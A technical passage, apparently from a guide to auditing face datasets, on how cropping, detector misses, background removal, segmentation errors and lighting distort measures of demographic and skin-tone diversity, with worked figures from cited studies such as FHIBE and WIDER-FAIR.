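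Alignment doesn't correct head turn, because a similarity transform only works within the plane of the picture. It can even make a turned face larger. When a head turns 45 degrees, the eyes appear 0.71 times as far apart, so a program that aligns on the eyes alone enlarges the face 1.41 times. If the template puts the mouth 40 pixels below the eyes, it lands 57 pixels below them instead, almost at the bottom edge of the crop. If the program also aligns on the corners of the mouth, 30 pixels apart in the template, the least-squares fit enlarges the face by only about 11% and leaves the eyes 28 pixels apart instead of 36. A face turned to the side therefore comes out narrower and slightly taller than the same face seen from the front.

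### Turned heads

Discarding faces that are turned too far from the camera, as Merler and colleagues did for *Diversity in Faces*, reduces variation in pose. But it also changes the demographic makeup of the sample if some groups turn away more often in their photographs.

Detectors also discard some faces by failing to find them. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2022) tested four detectors on 288 faces from the web. A face counted as found if the detector's box overlapped a hand-drawn reference box enough. The measure of overlap was intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At an IoU threshold of 0.6, MTCNN, an older and still popular detector, found 66% of frontal faces and 36% of profiles. DSFD, the best of the four, found 93% and 80%. The profile results for all four detectors are multiples of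 4%, which suggests the test included only about 25 profile faces, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pictures from two groups, and 40% of one group's pictures are profiles, compared with 10% of the other's. At MTCNN's detection rates, the detector finds 54% of the first group's faces and 63% of the second's, so the detected faces split 46/54 instead of 50/50. This happens even if the detector doesn't respond to skin tone.

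The alternative is to synthesise a frontal view. A program estimates the shape of the head, rotates it to face the camera, and fills in whatever the camera didn't see, which for a head in profile is half the face. The program may mirror the visible half, which copies its lighting too, or use a neural network that fills the gap with what was typical in its training pictures. In either case, the skin colour an auditor measures in the filled-in area depends partly on how the program filled it.

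Generated pixels may also be less faithful for some groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a set of photographs of consenting people that Sony AI built for fairness tests. In one test, a program encoded each aligned face as a list of numbers and redrew the face from that list, and a face recognition network compared the result with the original. The average similarity was 0.50 to 0.51 for the three lightest Fitzpatrick skin types and 0.44 for the two darkest. A second program had a smaller gap in the same direction. Neither program had to rotate the head, so the test is only indirect evidence about frontal views.

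Image generators can also make the faces of some groups too alike. Geradts used the generator Z-Image-Turbo to make synthetic people and discarded those who looked too much like others. This cost 70% of the West African faces but only 26% of the Northern European ones. A network with the same weakness would fill in the hidden halves of West African faces with too little variety, and a visual diversity score would then understate how much those people differ. For an audit of skin tone, discarding strongly turned faces and counting the losses by group seems safer.

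### Tight and loose crops

The crop can stop at the edge of the face or leave a margin around it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists two versions of FairFace, a widely used set of faces with race, sex and age labels, named 0.25 (the tighter crop) and 1.25. If a square face box has a margin of *m* face-widths on every side, it fills 1/(1 + 2*m*)² of the picture, which is 44% for a margin of 0.25 and 8% for 1.25. The looser crop is therefore mostly hair, clothes and background.

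A tight crop removes most of the hair. This helps when comparing skin tones, since hairstyles vary a lot and, as Terhörst and colleagues found, recognition vectors can encode them. But it makes labeling harder, because annotators often rely on hair to judge sex and can also use hair type as a cue for ethnicity. Tight crops also remove the surroundings that help people judge the lighting. An auditor can avoid this conflict by making loose and tight crops of the same images, then collecting labels on the loose ones and computing the measures on the tight ones.

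Detectors can also miss faces in images that have already been tightly cropped. *FairDeFace* (2025) compared five detectors on several face datasets, and MTCNN found nearly every face in all of them. RetinaFace, a newer detector, found almost every face in most of the datasets but only 28% in BFW, which is balanced by race and sex. SSD found almost none there. According to Geradts, BFW's images are already small crops, so a likely reason is that the faces fill too much of the frame. Mittal and colleagues also saw RetinaFace miss large faces, and in the FHIBE tests it did worst on faces more than 1,500 pixels tall. Running the detector once on the original photographs, before any cropping, avoids this problem.

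### Volume and race on aligned faces

Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, also named background colour and pose as factors that can make visual and demographic diversity diverge. They wrote that achieving both would require either aligning the pose and removing, or at least reducing, the background, or building the protected attributes into the model. They then trained a model on aligned faces to show that the two kinds of diversity can increase together.

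Their model is a classifier that compares each new image with a few learned typical examples, called prototypes, so that people can see what a decision rests on. An earlier model of this kind, ProtoVAE, keeps the prototypes of a class apart by pushing them towards right angles in feature space. Vectors can be at right angles and still occupy only a small region, so Kjærsgaard and colleagues replaced that rule with a penalty on small volumes:

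$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(\Phi_k^{\top}\Phi_k)}}$$

*K* is the number of classes, and $\Phi_k$ holds the prototypes of class *k* as its columns. The square root is the volume that the prototypes span. For two prototypes of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, the penalty is 2.29. If they are at right angles, the penalty is 1, and if both also double in length, it falls to 0.25. Training therefore pushes the prototypes apart and makes them longer. The resulting model is called PanVAE.

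The test used the cropped and aligned version of UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 faces labeled by sex and race. The model had to tell men from women. To measure demographic diversity, the researchers gave each prototype the race label of the nearest test image and computed the entropy of those labels. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Measure | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|
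| Entropy of race among prototypes | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| Accuracy, everyone (%) | 95.08 | 95.42 |
| Accuracy, White men (%) | 96.35 | 95.21 |
| Accuracy, Black women (%) | 91.67 | 94.90 |
| Gap between White men and Black women (points) | 4.69 | 0.32 |

The rise in entropy, 0.17, is modest. It increases the effective number of races among the prototypes from 3.5 to 4.2 if the entropy uses natural logarithms, or from 2.4 to 2.7 if it uses base 2. The standard deviations over the three runs were 0.06 and 0.07, so the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also describes only a handful of prototypes. The dataset itself was unchanged, with 23% White men and 9% Black women.

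The narrower accuracy gap is the more striking result. Accuracy rose 3.2 points for Black women and fell 1.1 points for White men, so about three quarters of the narrowing came from the improvement for Black women. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

Kjærsgaard and colleagues reported no comparison with unaligned images, so the experiment does not show how much alignment contributed. Both models were trained on the same aligned faces and differed only in the rule for spreading out the prototypes. Measuring the effect of alignment would require training each model on both the original and the aligned pictures, for four runs in total. If PanVAE's entropy gain shrank or reversed on the original pictures, that would support the explanation based on pose and background. The paper's argument for alignment is plausible, and its results are evidence that volume and racial diversity can rise together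 on aligned faces.

Differences in expression remain after alignment, as the prototypes show. PanVAE's faces ranged from neutral expressions to full smiles with visible teeth, while ProtoVAE's men all had fairly neutral faces with closed mouths. The volume penalty rewarded variety in expression as well as race, since it does not separate the two.

### Faces the detector misses

A detector that misses some groups more often changes the composition of the dataset before anyone measures it. If group *i* has share $f_i$ and the detector finds a fraction $r_i$ of its faces, the share after detection is

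$$f_i' = \frac{f_i r_i}{\sum_j f_j r_j} .$$

FHIBE is the largest test with self-reported skin tones. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, with one or two people in each (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Sony AI hired companies to recruit adults in many countries. Participants signed consent forms, could withdraw later, and earned at least the local minimum wage. They used their own cameras in everyday settings and reported their age, pronouns and ancestry. They also chose their skin tone from six colour patches representing the Fitzpatrick types. Annotators drew the face boxes and marked the landmarks. Users may not train models on the pictures, except to detect or reduce bias.

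FHIBE is unusual in having more dark-skinned than light-skinned people. Its cropped faces include 3,151 of skin type VI, the darkest, and 533 of type I, the lightest. The dataset over-represents younger adults and people of African and Asian ancestry, and under-represents older people.

Sony AI's researchers ran MTCNN and RetinaFace on FHIBE and on WIDER FACE, a standard set of crowded and often difficult web photographs. They measured average recall, explained below, where higher is better.

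| Fitzpatrick type | MTCNN on FHIBE | RetinaFace on FHIBE | MTCNN on WIDER FACE | RetinaFace on WIDER FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI (darkest) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| V | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| IV | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| III | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| II | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| I (lightest) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

MTCNN did worst on the darkest skin in both WIDER FACE and FHIBE, while RetinaFace did almost equally well across skin tones. RetinaFace was trained on WIDER FACE, which may have helped it on that dataset but can't explain its similar scores across skin tones on FHIBE.

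These scores are average recall, the share of faces found, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so MTCNN's 0.63 does not mean that it missed 37% of the darkest faces. A detector would score 0.70 if it found every face with an IoU of 0.82, which passes seven of the ten thresholds, or if it missed 30% of the faces and drew perfect boxes around the others. Only the second detector would shrink a dataset. MTCNN's gap could come from missed faces, less accurate boxes, or both.

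Reference boxes can also add errors. Mittal and colleagues found that some faces counted as missed only because annotators drew loose boxes and detectors drew tight ones. A 70-pixel square inside a 100-pixel square has an IoU of 0.49, just below the lowest usual threshold of 0.5, although the detector plainly found the face. In their test set this affected men in particular and probably exaggerated the detection gap between men and women. For an audit, a low threshold such as 0.5 or a check by eye is more useful than a strict threshold.

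The FHIBE researchers also compared median scores, measuring the gap as one minus the worst group's median divided by the best group's. For MTCNN, the gap between skin types was 0.12, and the worst group was type I, not type VI. The two summaries disagree partly because the medians are coarse. With ten thresholds, the score for a single face is always a multiple of 0.1, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a gap of 0.125. The gap was larger for body pose, at 0.38 between people lying down and people swimming. RetinaFace's similar averages also hide differences between smaller groups, such as a gap of 0.22 between people over 60 with type V skin and people under 30 with type II skin.

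In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) measured detection rates by group. After they removed images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, a single annotator labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of people in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE. The researchers trained another detector, YOLOv5, several times, leaving one ethnic group out of the training data each time, and tested it on images of similar difficulty for every group. The table gives the percentage of faces found, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65.

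| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

The detector found Black faces least often in every run, and leaving Black faces out of training made it worse at finding them. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not harm detection of those groups as much. Too few training examples can't fully explain these differences, because the detector found White faces less often than Asian and Indian faces even though about 71% of the labelled faces were White. *WIDER-FAIR* relies on one person's judgement of ethnicity.

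*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found that every detector it tested did significantly worse on people with Fitzpatrick types IV to VI than on people with types I to III. RetinaFace scored evenly across skin tones on FHIBE, so such a gap isn't inevitable, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a given detector has none.

But a gap of this size has little effect on the demographic shares. At the detection rates in the last row of the *WIDER-FAIR* table, a dataset that is half Black and half White is 49.2% Black after detection, and a Black share of 10% becomes 9.7%. Later steps can add losses, but detection alone would hardly change the entropy.

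Detector settings can have a much larger effect. Geradts ran the detector SCRFD on pictures of 4,991 synthetic people in passport photographs, everyday scenes and simulated surveillance footage, and it found no face in 14.9% of the pictures. Using a second detector wherever SCRFD failed reduced this to 3.4%. A commercial system failed on 22% with its default minimum distance between the eyes, and on 3.3% with a lower minimum. Most of the lost pictures were small faces from surveillance stills and video. A group whose pictures come mainly from such cameras would be sharply undercounted, even if the detector worked equally well on all skin tones. Geradts recommends reporting the detector's settings and the failure rate for each group.

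FHIBE itself shows how a sample changes on the way to alignment. Its cropped set has 10,941 faces, and the aligned set has 8,370 faces of 1,824 people, so 157 people disappear altogether. The losses differ by skin type:

| Fitzpatrick type | Cropped faces | Aligned faces | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI (darkest) | 3,151 | 2,671 | 15% |
| V | 1,948 | 1,519 | 22% |
| IV | 1,950 | 1,402 | 28% |
| III | 1,961 | 1,390 | 29% |
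| II | 1,398 | 1,012 | 28% |
| I (lightest) | 533 | 376 | 29% |

The group with the darkest skin lost the smallest proportion of its faces, the opposite of what one would expect from MTCNN's scores, and its share of the set rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. This may have more to do with the photographs than with skin tone. The FHIBE researchers noted that people in pictures from Angola tended to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the frame, which makes faces easier to process. The entropy over the six skin types fell only from 2.44 to 2.40 bits, though almost a quarter of the faces were lost. An auditor can make the same table for any dataset by labelling the people before running the detector. If the labels are assigned afterwards from the crops, nobody can tell which groups the missing faces came from.

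## Removing the background

Even a tight crop usually leaves a strip of wall, street or sky around the head. Background removal programs identify which pixels belong to the person and overwrite the rest with a uniform fill. The choice of pixels and the choice of fill can both change a diversity score, and the programs make more mistakes on some people than on others.

### Labelling every pixel

A segmentation network sorts each pixel into a class, such as person or background. A face-parsing network uses finer classes, such as skin, eyebrows, lips, hair and neck. For each pixel the network calculates a score $s_c$ for every class *c* and turns the scores into probabilities:

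$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The program gives each pixel its most probable class. A hairline pixel with scores of 2 for skin, 1.5 for hair and −1 for background has probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%, so the program labels it skin. Networks learn to do this from pictures in which people have marked each part by hand. A common source is CelebAMask-HQ, which has 30,000 celebrity portraits labelled with 19 classes.

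The program then builds a mask, with $m_p = 1$ for each pixel *p* it keeps and 0 for the others, and computes the new picture as

$$x'_p = m_p x_p + (1 - m_p) f,$$

where $f$ is the fill colour. Some programs allow values between 0 and 1 along the edge, so that wisps of hair blend into the fill.

### Hair, headscarves, beards and necks

Removing the background requires deciding which segmentation classes count as the person. Hair matters most, because it takes up so much of the picture. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) measured the share of each picture that BiSeNet, a widely used segmentation network, labelled as hair. The share was most often between 40% and 50% for Caucasian women, ranged widely between 10% and 50% for African-American women, and was usually under 20% for men of both groups, with many at zero. Dropping hair from the mask therefore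 replaces a far larger part of the women's pictures with fill, which makes them look more alike, but keeping it means that every change of hairstyle counts as visual diversity.

CelebAMask-HQ has a class for hats but none for headscarves, so a network trained on it may label a headscarf as hat, clothing or hair. Removing the scarf with the background leaves only an oval of face, while keeping it means the colour of the fabric counts as part of the person.

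Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) write in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* that "hair segmentation" in the research literature usually means scalp hair only. A beard may then be labelled as skin and distort the measured skin tone. The neck is skin, but the chin often shades it, and clothing reflects the occasion more than the person.

An auditor can avoid most of these conflicts with two masks. One keeps only facial skin, without eyes, lips or beard, for measuring skin tone. The other keeps the whole head, for comparing pictures. The audit report should list the classes in each mask.

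### Choosing a fill

The removed background is usually filled with black, a fixed grey, the picture's mean colour, or a blurred copy of the original background. The earlier pixel example, in which a plain wall covers half the frame, shows how much these fills differ. One pair of pictures shows the same person against a white wall and a mid-grey wall, and another shows two people with different skin tones against the same wall. The table gives the mean squared difference between the pictures in each pair.

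| Treatment of the wall | Same person, different walls | Different skin, same wall |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Blurred | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Picture's own mean colour | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Black or fixed grey | 0 | 0.010 |

Blurring a plain wall does almost nothing, because the wall has no detail to lose. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on image-reading chatbots, notes that blur keeps the broad colour and illumination of the area it covers. Filling the background with the mean colour also preserves some of the wall's influence, because the wall is part of the mean. Here the white wall makes the fill 0.25 brighter than the grey wall does, and the wall still has 2.8 times as much influence as the skin. In a tight crop with 60% skin and 15% wall, the wall's influence is negligible, at 0.0008 compared with 0.026 for the skin.

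Replacing every background with the same colour removes the original backgrounds but adds identical pixels to all the pictures. Suppose the face fills half of each frame, and the face halves of two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.8. With a black fill, the whole pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and the pair has a Vendi Score of 1.38. With a grey fill about as bright as the faces, the similarity rises to 0.9 and the score falls to 1.22. Scores are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same fill.

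Neural networks complicate this further because they react to the mask itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, on photographs of objects with small squares blacked out. When half of each picture was blacked out, the network's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, because the grid of black squares had become the most informative part of the picture.

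Grey is more neutral than black in one sense. Many networks first subtract a standard mean colour and divide by a standard deviation, which turns that mean grey into 0 and black into about −2. But *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that both black and grey fills disturbed ResNet-50 much more than a method that masks the network's intermediate layers as well as the picture. Vision transformers offer a simpler solution because they cut a picture into tiles, and a program can leave out the unwanted ones. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer mostly kept its original answers with large parts of the picture missing.

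Neither study used faces, and one smooth outline around a head is probably less disruptive than scattered squares. Still, an auditor who uses a convolutional network should compute the score with two fixed fills. If the ranking of two datasets changes with the fill, the score is not measuring the people.

### Backgrounds that differ between groups

Backgrounds often vary with demographic group, so they can bias measurements rather than only add noise. They can vary with group even in a dataset designed to prevent it.

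*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used a synthetic dataset whose creators varied one attribute at a time. A generator made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, covering three races and two genders. Everything else, including the background, was supposed to stay the same. For every pixel position, the researchers recorded which of two versions was brighter and averaged the result over the 100 starting faces. Images labelled Asian had the lightest backgrounds, and those labelled White had the darkest.

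This method measures how often one background is brighter, but not by how much. If one version is brighter in 70 cases and darker in 30, the result is 0.4 whether the gap is tiny or large. Hausladen and colleagues gave the size of the gap only for men and women, with the women's backgrounds about 4% darker. The racial gap may be just as small. It probably arose because the generator learned from photographs in which race and background were already correlated.

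A correlation like this can make a bad measure look good. If a visual diversity score rises on these faces as the mix of races becomes more even, the score may be responding to the walls behind them. It would then fail on photographs whose backgrounds are unrelated to race. Software that guesses people's race for a count can also rely on the background.

In ordinary photographs the correlation can be much stronger. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid different parts of pictures and trained classifiers to predict whether each picture was labelled female or male. Their main source was COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, with labels taken from people's captions. They reported the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other. Guessing gives 50%.

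| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4 |
| Person only, on black | 92.7 |
| Background only, person blacked out along the outline | 79.6 |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8 |
| Background only, person covered by a rectangle | 70.8 |
| Positions of 17 body points | 64.8 |
| White rectangle in place of the person, on black | 58.0 |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0 |

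Even an image's average colour, given as three numbers, predicted its gender label better than chance. The researchers suggested that many pictures labelled male show grassy sports fields, while many labelled female show a person, generally light-skinned, up close. They also found that when one method trained a network to erase gender cues from pictures, 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background. They concluded that removing such cues from these datasets is "largely infeasible", partly because recognising objects may depend on them, and recommended models and tests that take gender into account.

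Meister and colleagues asked whether hiding the person hides gender, whereas an auditor of face datasets wants to keep the person and remove the scene. Their result is encouraging for the auditor. Blacking out the background caused a drop of only 0.7 points, so nearly all the usable information about gender remained.

Later work found that backgrounds also distort tests of bias. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, repeated the prediction test on four benchmarks with equal numbers of women and men. With a black rectangle over the person, a classifier still guessed gender correctly 58% to 66% of the time. They then blurred the backgrounds slightly and measured how far a model's bias score moved:

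$$\Delta = 100 \times \left| \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{changed}}}{M_{\text{original}}} \right|$$

For models that answer questions about pictures, $M$ was the gap between men and women in how often the model answered yes to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" On COCO, a slight blur moved LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166% and that of the older LLaVA-1.5 by 6%. The largest figures need some caution, since a small original gap inflates a percentage and the blur itself may affect a network. But a person would see the same people in both versions, so the instability is real. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing Δ next to the bias score, and auditors can do the same for a diversity score.

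*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Sony AI's paper on FHIBE, gives Vendi Scores for diversity on whole pictures and on the same pictures with everything outside the rectangle around each person masked. The scores use features from SEER, a general-purpose network.

| Dataset | Whole picture | Person's rectangle only | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | 151.22 | 53.87 | 64% |
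| FACET | 93.53 | 27.48 | 71% |
| COCO | 86.17 | 33.47 | 61% |
| FHIBE | 69.61 | 28.70 | 59% |

FACET, a fairness benchmark of photographs licensed from a third party, scores a third higher than FHIBE on whole pictures but slightly lower when the background is masked. The masked scores still depend on pose, clothing and the size of the rectangle, so FHIBE's narrow lead is weak evidence about skin tone. Some of the drop in scores after masking must also come from the fill that replaces the background, because it makes all the pictures more alike.

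### What stays after the background is gone

The outline of the mask still carries information. In the COCO test, a white silhouette alone gave an AUC of 74.8%. A head's outline is less informative than a body's, but it still shows hairstyle, headwear and how far the head is turned. A black fill also creates a sharper edge around light skin than around dark skin, which could add a difference to the feature vectors that is unrelated to the faces themselves. Putting the same oval mask over every aligned face makes the outlines identical, but it cuts off some chins and ears and leaves a little background beside narrow or turned faces.

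Removing the background from a photo does not remove the light that the surroundings cast on the skin. A green wall beside someone's face tints the cheek, and the tint remains after the wall is overwritten.

Removing the background also leaves the camera's adjustments in place. Many cameras set exposure and colour balance from the whole scene, so the background has already changed the skin pixels. Take a simple camera that scales each picture to an average brightness of 0.3. A face with a brightness of 0.3 fills a quarter of the frame, clothes at 0.2 fill another quarter, and a wall fills the rest. With a bright wall (0.8), the average is 0.525, and the camera darkens the face to 0.17. With a dark wall (0.2), the average is 0.225, and the camera brightens the face to 0.40. The same face is more than twice as bright in the second picture, and removing the wall deletes the evidence of why.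 Phones that set exposure from the face reduce this effect. Auditors should keep the original pictures, because the background can help them judge the light.

### Mask errors by group

*Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced Meta's general-purpose segmentation model, found no significant difference across six perceived skin types in how well the model outlined whole people, though it did find signs of a gender gap for clothing. The model's successor, described in *SAM 2* (2024), had a gender gap for people as well. When a user marked a person in a video with one click, the masks scored 81.9 out of 100 for men and 75.1 for women. With three clicks, the scores were 95.1 and 94.1. After one click the model often outlined only part of the person, so an automatic pipeline that places one point on each face needs checking.

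Hair is harder to segment. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment* (2026) reports notably worse hair masks on very dark skin, where hair and skin have similar colours. The paper used close-ups of skin and doesn't give a figure for each skin tone, but the same lack of contrast affects hairlines and beards in portraits.

Ozturk and colleagues measured the gap for beards by training a network on hand-marked portraits and testing it on 100 African-American and 100 Caucasian men from another dataset. The overlap with the hand-drawn masks (IoU) was 79.1% for African-American men and 81.8% for Caucasian men. Beard size may explain much of the gap. The African-American men's beards covered 5.4% of the picture on average, against 6.3%, and small areas score lower on IoU because the edge makes up more of them. Two people marking the same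 200 pictures had an IoU of only 78.4%, so the network agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. The network's IoU on stubble was 64.3%.

In the FHIBE tests, the face-parsing network also did worse on older people, and the researchers traced much of this to grey and white facial hair.

Such errors change the measured skin tone more when the contrast between the skin and the mislabelled pixels is greater. If a tenth of the pixels in a skin mask are black hair, with a lightness of 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, average lightness falls from 65 to 60 for a light-skinned person and from 35 to 33 for a dark-skinned one. If the hair is a grey beard with a lightness of 75, the dark-skinned person's average rises from 35 to 39. Black hair is hardest to separate from dark skin, but it changes the average fairly little, while a grey beard can make a dark-skinned man look lighter than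 he is. Shrinking the skin mask by a few pixels removes many of the doubtful pixels along its edge.

### Whether to remove the background after a tight crop

Removing the background is worth doing when the audit compares pictures by raw pixels or with a general-purpose network such as SEER. Even in the tight crop described earlier, the wall contributed 1.6 times as much to the measured difference as skin tone did. Removal matters most when the background varies with demographic group, or when one dataset was shot in a studio and the other on the street.

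Cropping an image to the face usually removes enough of the background for face recognition vectors. *CounterFace* (2024) changed single attributes of synthetic faces and found that headbands, scarves and hair colour had a negligible effect on whether recognition systems still matched the person, with a few exceptions such as shoulder-length hair on East Asian men. The background left in a crop should matter even less, since it is further from the face. However, the test counted only failed matches, and a vector can move some distance without causing one.

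A crop is also enough if every picture has the same plain backdrop, since removing it would only add mask errors. The background does not affect counts of labelled groups once people have assigned the labels. Skin tone measurements need a skin mask but no fill, because they ignore everything outside the mask.

An auditor who is unsure whether the background affects the diversity score can compute the score with and without it on a few hundred cropped faces. If the score changes by only a few percent and the datasets rank in the same order, the background can be left in.

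## Measuring skin tone when the lighting varies

Counting skin tones directly avoids the main weakness of visual diversity scores, which respond to any difference between pictures. But the skin color in a photo depends on the lighting and the camera's settings as well as on the person. Varied lighting can make a dataset with one skin tone appear to have several, or make different tones look the same.

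### Albedo and light

Albedo is the share of incoming light that a surface reflects. If skin behaves like a matt surface, the brightness of a pixel is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{brightness} = \text{albedo} \times \text{light}$$

Skin that reflects 34% of the light has a brightness of 0.17 under a light of strength 0.5, the same as skin that reflects 17% under a light of strength 1. Doubling the fraction of light the skin reflects (its albedo) and halving the light always gives the same pixel, so no program can work out the skin tone from the face's pixels alone. The camera's exposure also multiplies the brightness, so a longer exposure has the same effect as a stronger lamp.

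A program therefore has to guess which combination of skin tone and lighting is more likely, and the guess depends on its training data. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* that most programs that build 3D faces from photographs were biased towards light skin and tended to interpret a dark-skinned face as a light-skinned one in dim light. One cause was that the most widely used statistical model of face colour came from scans of 200 White people.

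### The Individual Typology Angle

The Individual Typology Angle (ITA) is $\arctan\left((L^*-50)/b^*\right) \times 180/\pi$, where lightness $L^*$ runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and $b^*$ is negative for bluish colours. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard thresholds for six bands. The last column shows the lightness each band covers when $b^*$ is 18.

| Band | ITA (degrees) | Lightness if b* = 18 |
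|---|---|---|
| Very light | above 55 | above 75.7 |
| Light | 41 to 55 | 65.6 to 75.7 |
| Intermediate | 28 to 41 | 59.6 to 65.6 |
| Tan | 10 to 28 | 53.2 to 59.6 |
| Brown | −30 to 10 | 39.6 to 53.2 |
| Dark | below −30 | below 39.6 |

Skin with $L^*$ = 65 and $b^*$ = 18 has an ITA of arctan(15/18) = 40 degrees, which is intermediate. Halving the light while leaving the camera unchanged multiplies both $L^*$ + 16 and $b^*$ by 0.794, because both are proportional to the cube root of the light's intensity. $L^*$ falls to 81 × 0.794 − 16 = 48.3 and $b^*$ to 14.3. The ITA becomes arctan(−1.7/14.3) = −7 degrees, which is brown, two bands darker.

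Brighter light can give a darker-skinned person nearly the same measurements. Skin with $L^*$ = 35 and $b^*$ = 15 has an ITA of −45 degrees, which is dark. Doubling the light raises $L^*$ to 48.3 and $b^*$ to 18.9, and the ITA becomes −5 degrees. The two people then have the same lightness and almost the same angle, although one would reflect four times as much light as the other under the same lighting.

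These shifts distort demographic counts. If 100 people all have the lighter skin and half of them stand in the dimmer light, they split evenly between two ITA bands, and the entropy is 1 bit even though the dataset has only one skin tone. If instead 50 lighter-skinned people stand in the dim light and 50 darker-skinned people stand in the bright light, all 100 count as brown and the entropy is zero despite the two skin tones.

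Real datasets show shifts of this size. *SAMA* (2026), a paper on measuring heart rate from face videos, reports ITA values from −90 to 94 degrees across five public datasets, mainly because of exposure and white balance. Participants in one of them, PURE, are light-skinned but dimly exposed, and their median ITA was −46 degrees, well inside the dark band. An angle above 90 requires a negative $b^*$, so some skin measured as slightly blue.

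Such errors also appear in published labels. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) show seven faces from *Diversity in Faces* with ITA values between −40 and −85, which put them in the dark band. They judge all seven to be misclassified.

Even under perfect lighting, ITA's six bands divide skin tones unevenly. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, point out that the ITA formula ignores $a^*$, the position between green and red, and that its fixed reference lightness of 50 has no theoretical basis. They built a ten-colour scale from 2,517 skin measurements, with lightness in equal steps from 70 down to 20. Four of the ten colours fall in ITA's dark band, and none falls in the light band. An audit that uses the six bands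 would therefore count four clearly different dark tones as one.

### Photographs against a colour meter

The best test of skin tone measurements from photographs is *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021). It studied 345 people at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. Of these, 181 described themselves as Black and 164 as White. A handheld colour meter, placed against each cheekbone, gave the reference value. The meter lights the skin with its own lamps, so the lighting in the room doesn't affect it. The researchers then computed the average lightness of each person's face in about 18 photographs from various cameras, some taken the same day and some up to five years earlier.

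The measured lightness of a single person ranged over an average of 38 units for Black participants and 39 for White participants, while the average Black and average White participants differed by 13 units. Both averages exceed the 36 units between "very light" and "dark" in the table above.

The range is a worst case, because it compares the lightest and darkest of about 18 pictures. If the measurements are normally distributed, a range of 38 over 18 pictures implies a standard deviation of about 10, and two random photographs of the same person differ by about 12 units on average, which is still almost as much as the difference between the two groups.

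Most of this variation came from the cameras. The room had the same office lighting throughout, so changes in the lamps can't explain it. Subtracting each camera's average lightness reduced the variation more than any other single step. Web photographs come from unknown cameras under unknown lighting, so their errors are unlikely to be smaller.

Photographs can still give good measurements when the conditions are controlled. For the loosely controlled pictures, the correlation with the colour meter readings was 0.45. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers used only pictures from one day and adjusted for the camera, and to 0.92 for pictures from a single webcam in front of a neutral grey background, after they subtracted the lightness of the background.

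Poor measurements can also lead to wrong conclusions about the causes of face recognition errors. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on a person's sex, age and true skin lightness, plus random noise, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the factors that explained the scores, and repeated this for 1,000 random resamples of the participants. When lightness was measured with the colour meter, 97.2% of the selected models included lightness and 16.5% included race. When it was measured from the loosely controlled photographs, 29.2% included lightness and 99.6% included race.

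Race predicted true lightness better than the photographs did. The two race categories accounted for 72% of the variation in the colour meter's readings, while the photographs, with a correlation of 0.45, accounted for about 20%. The procedure therefore selected race as the better stand-in for skin tone, although race had no effect of its own.

### The case against Fitzpatrick types

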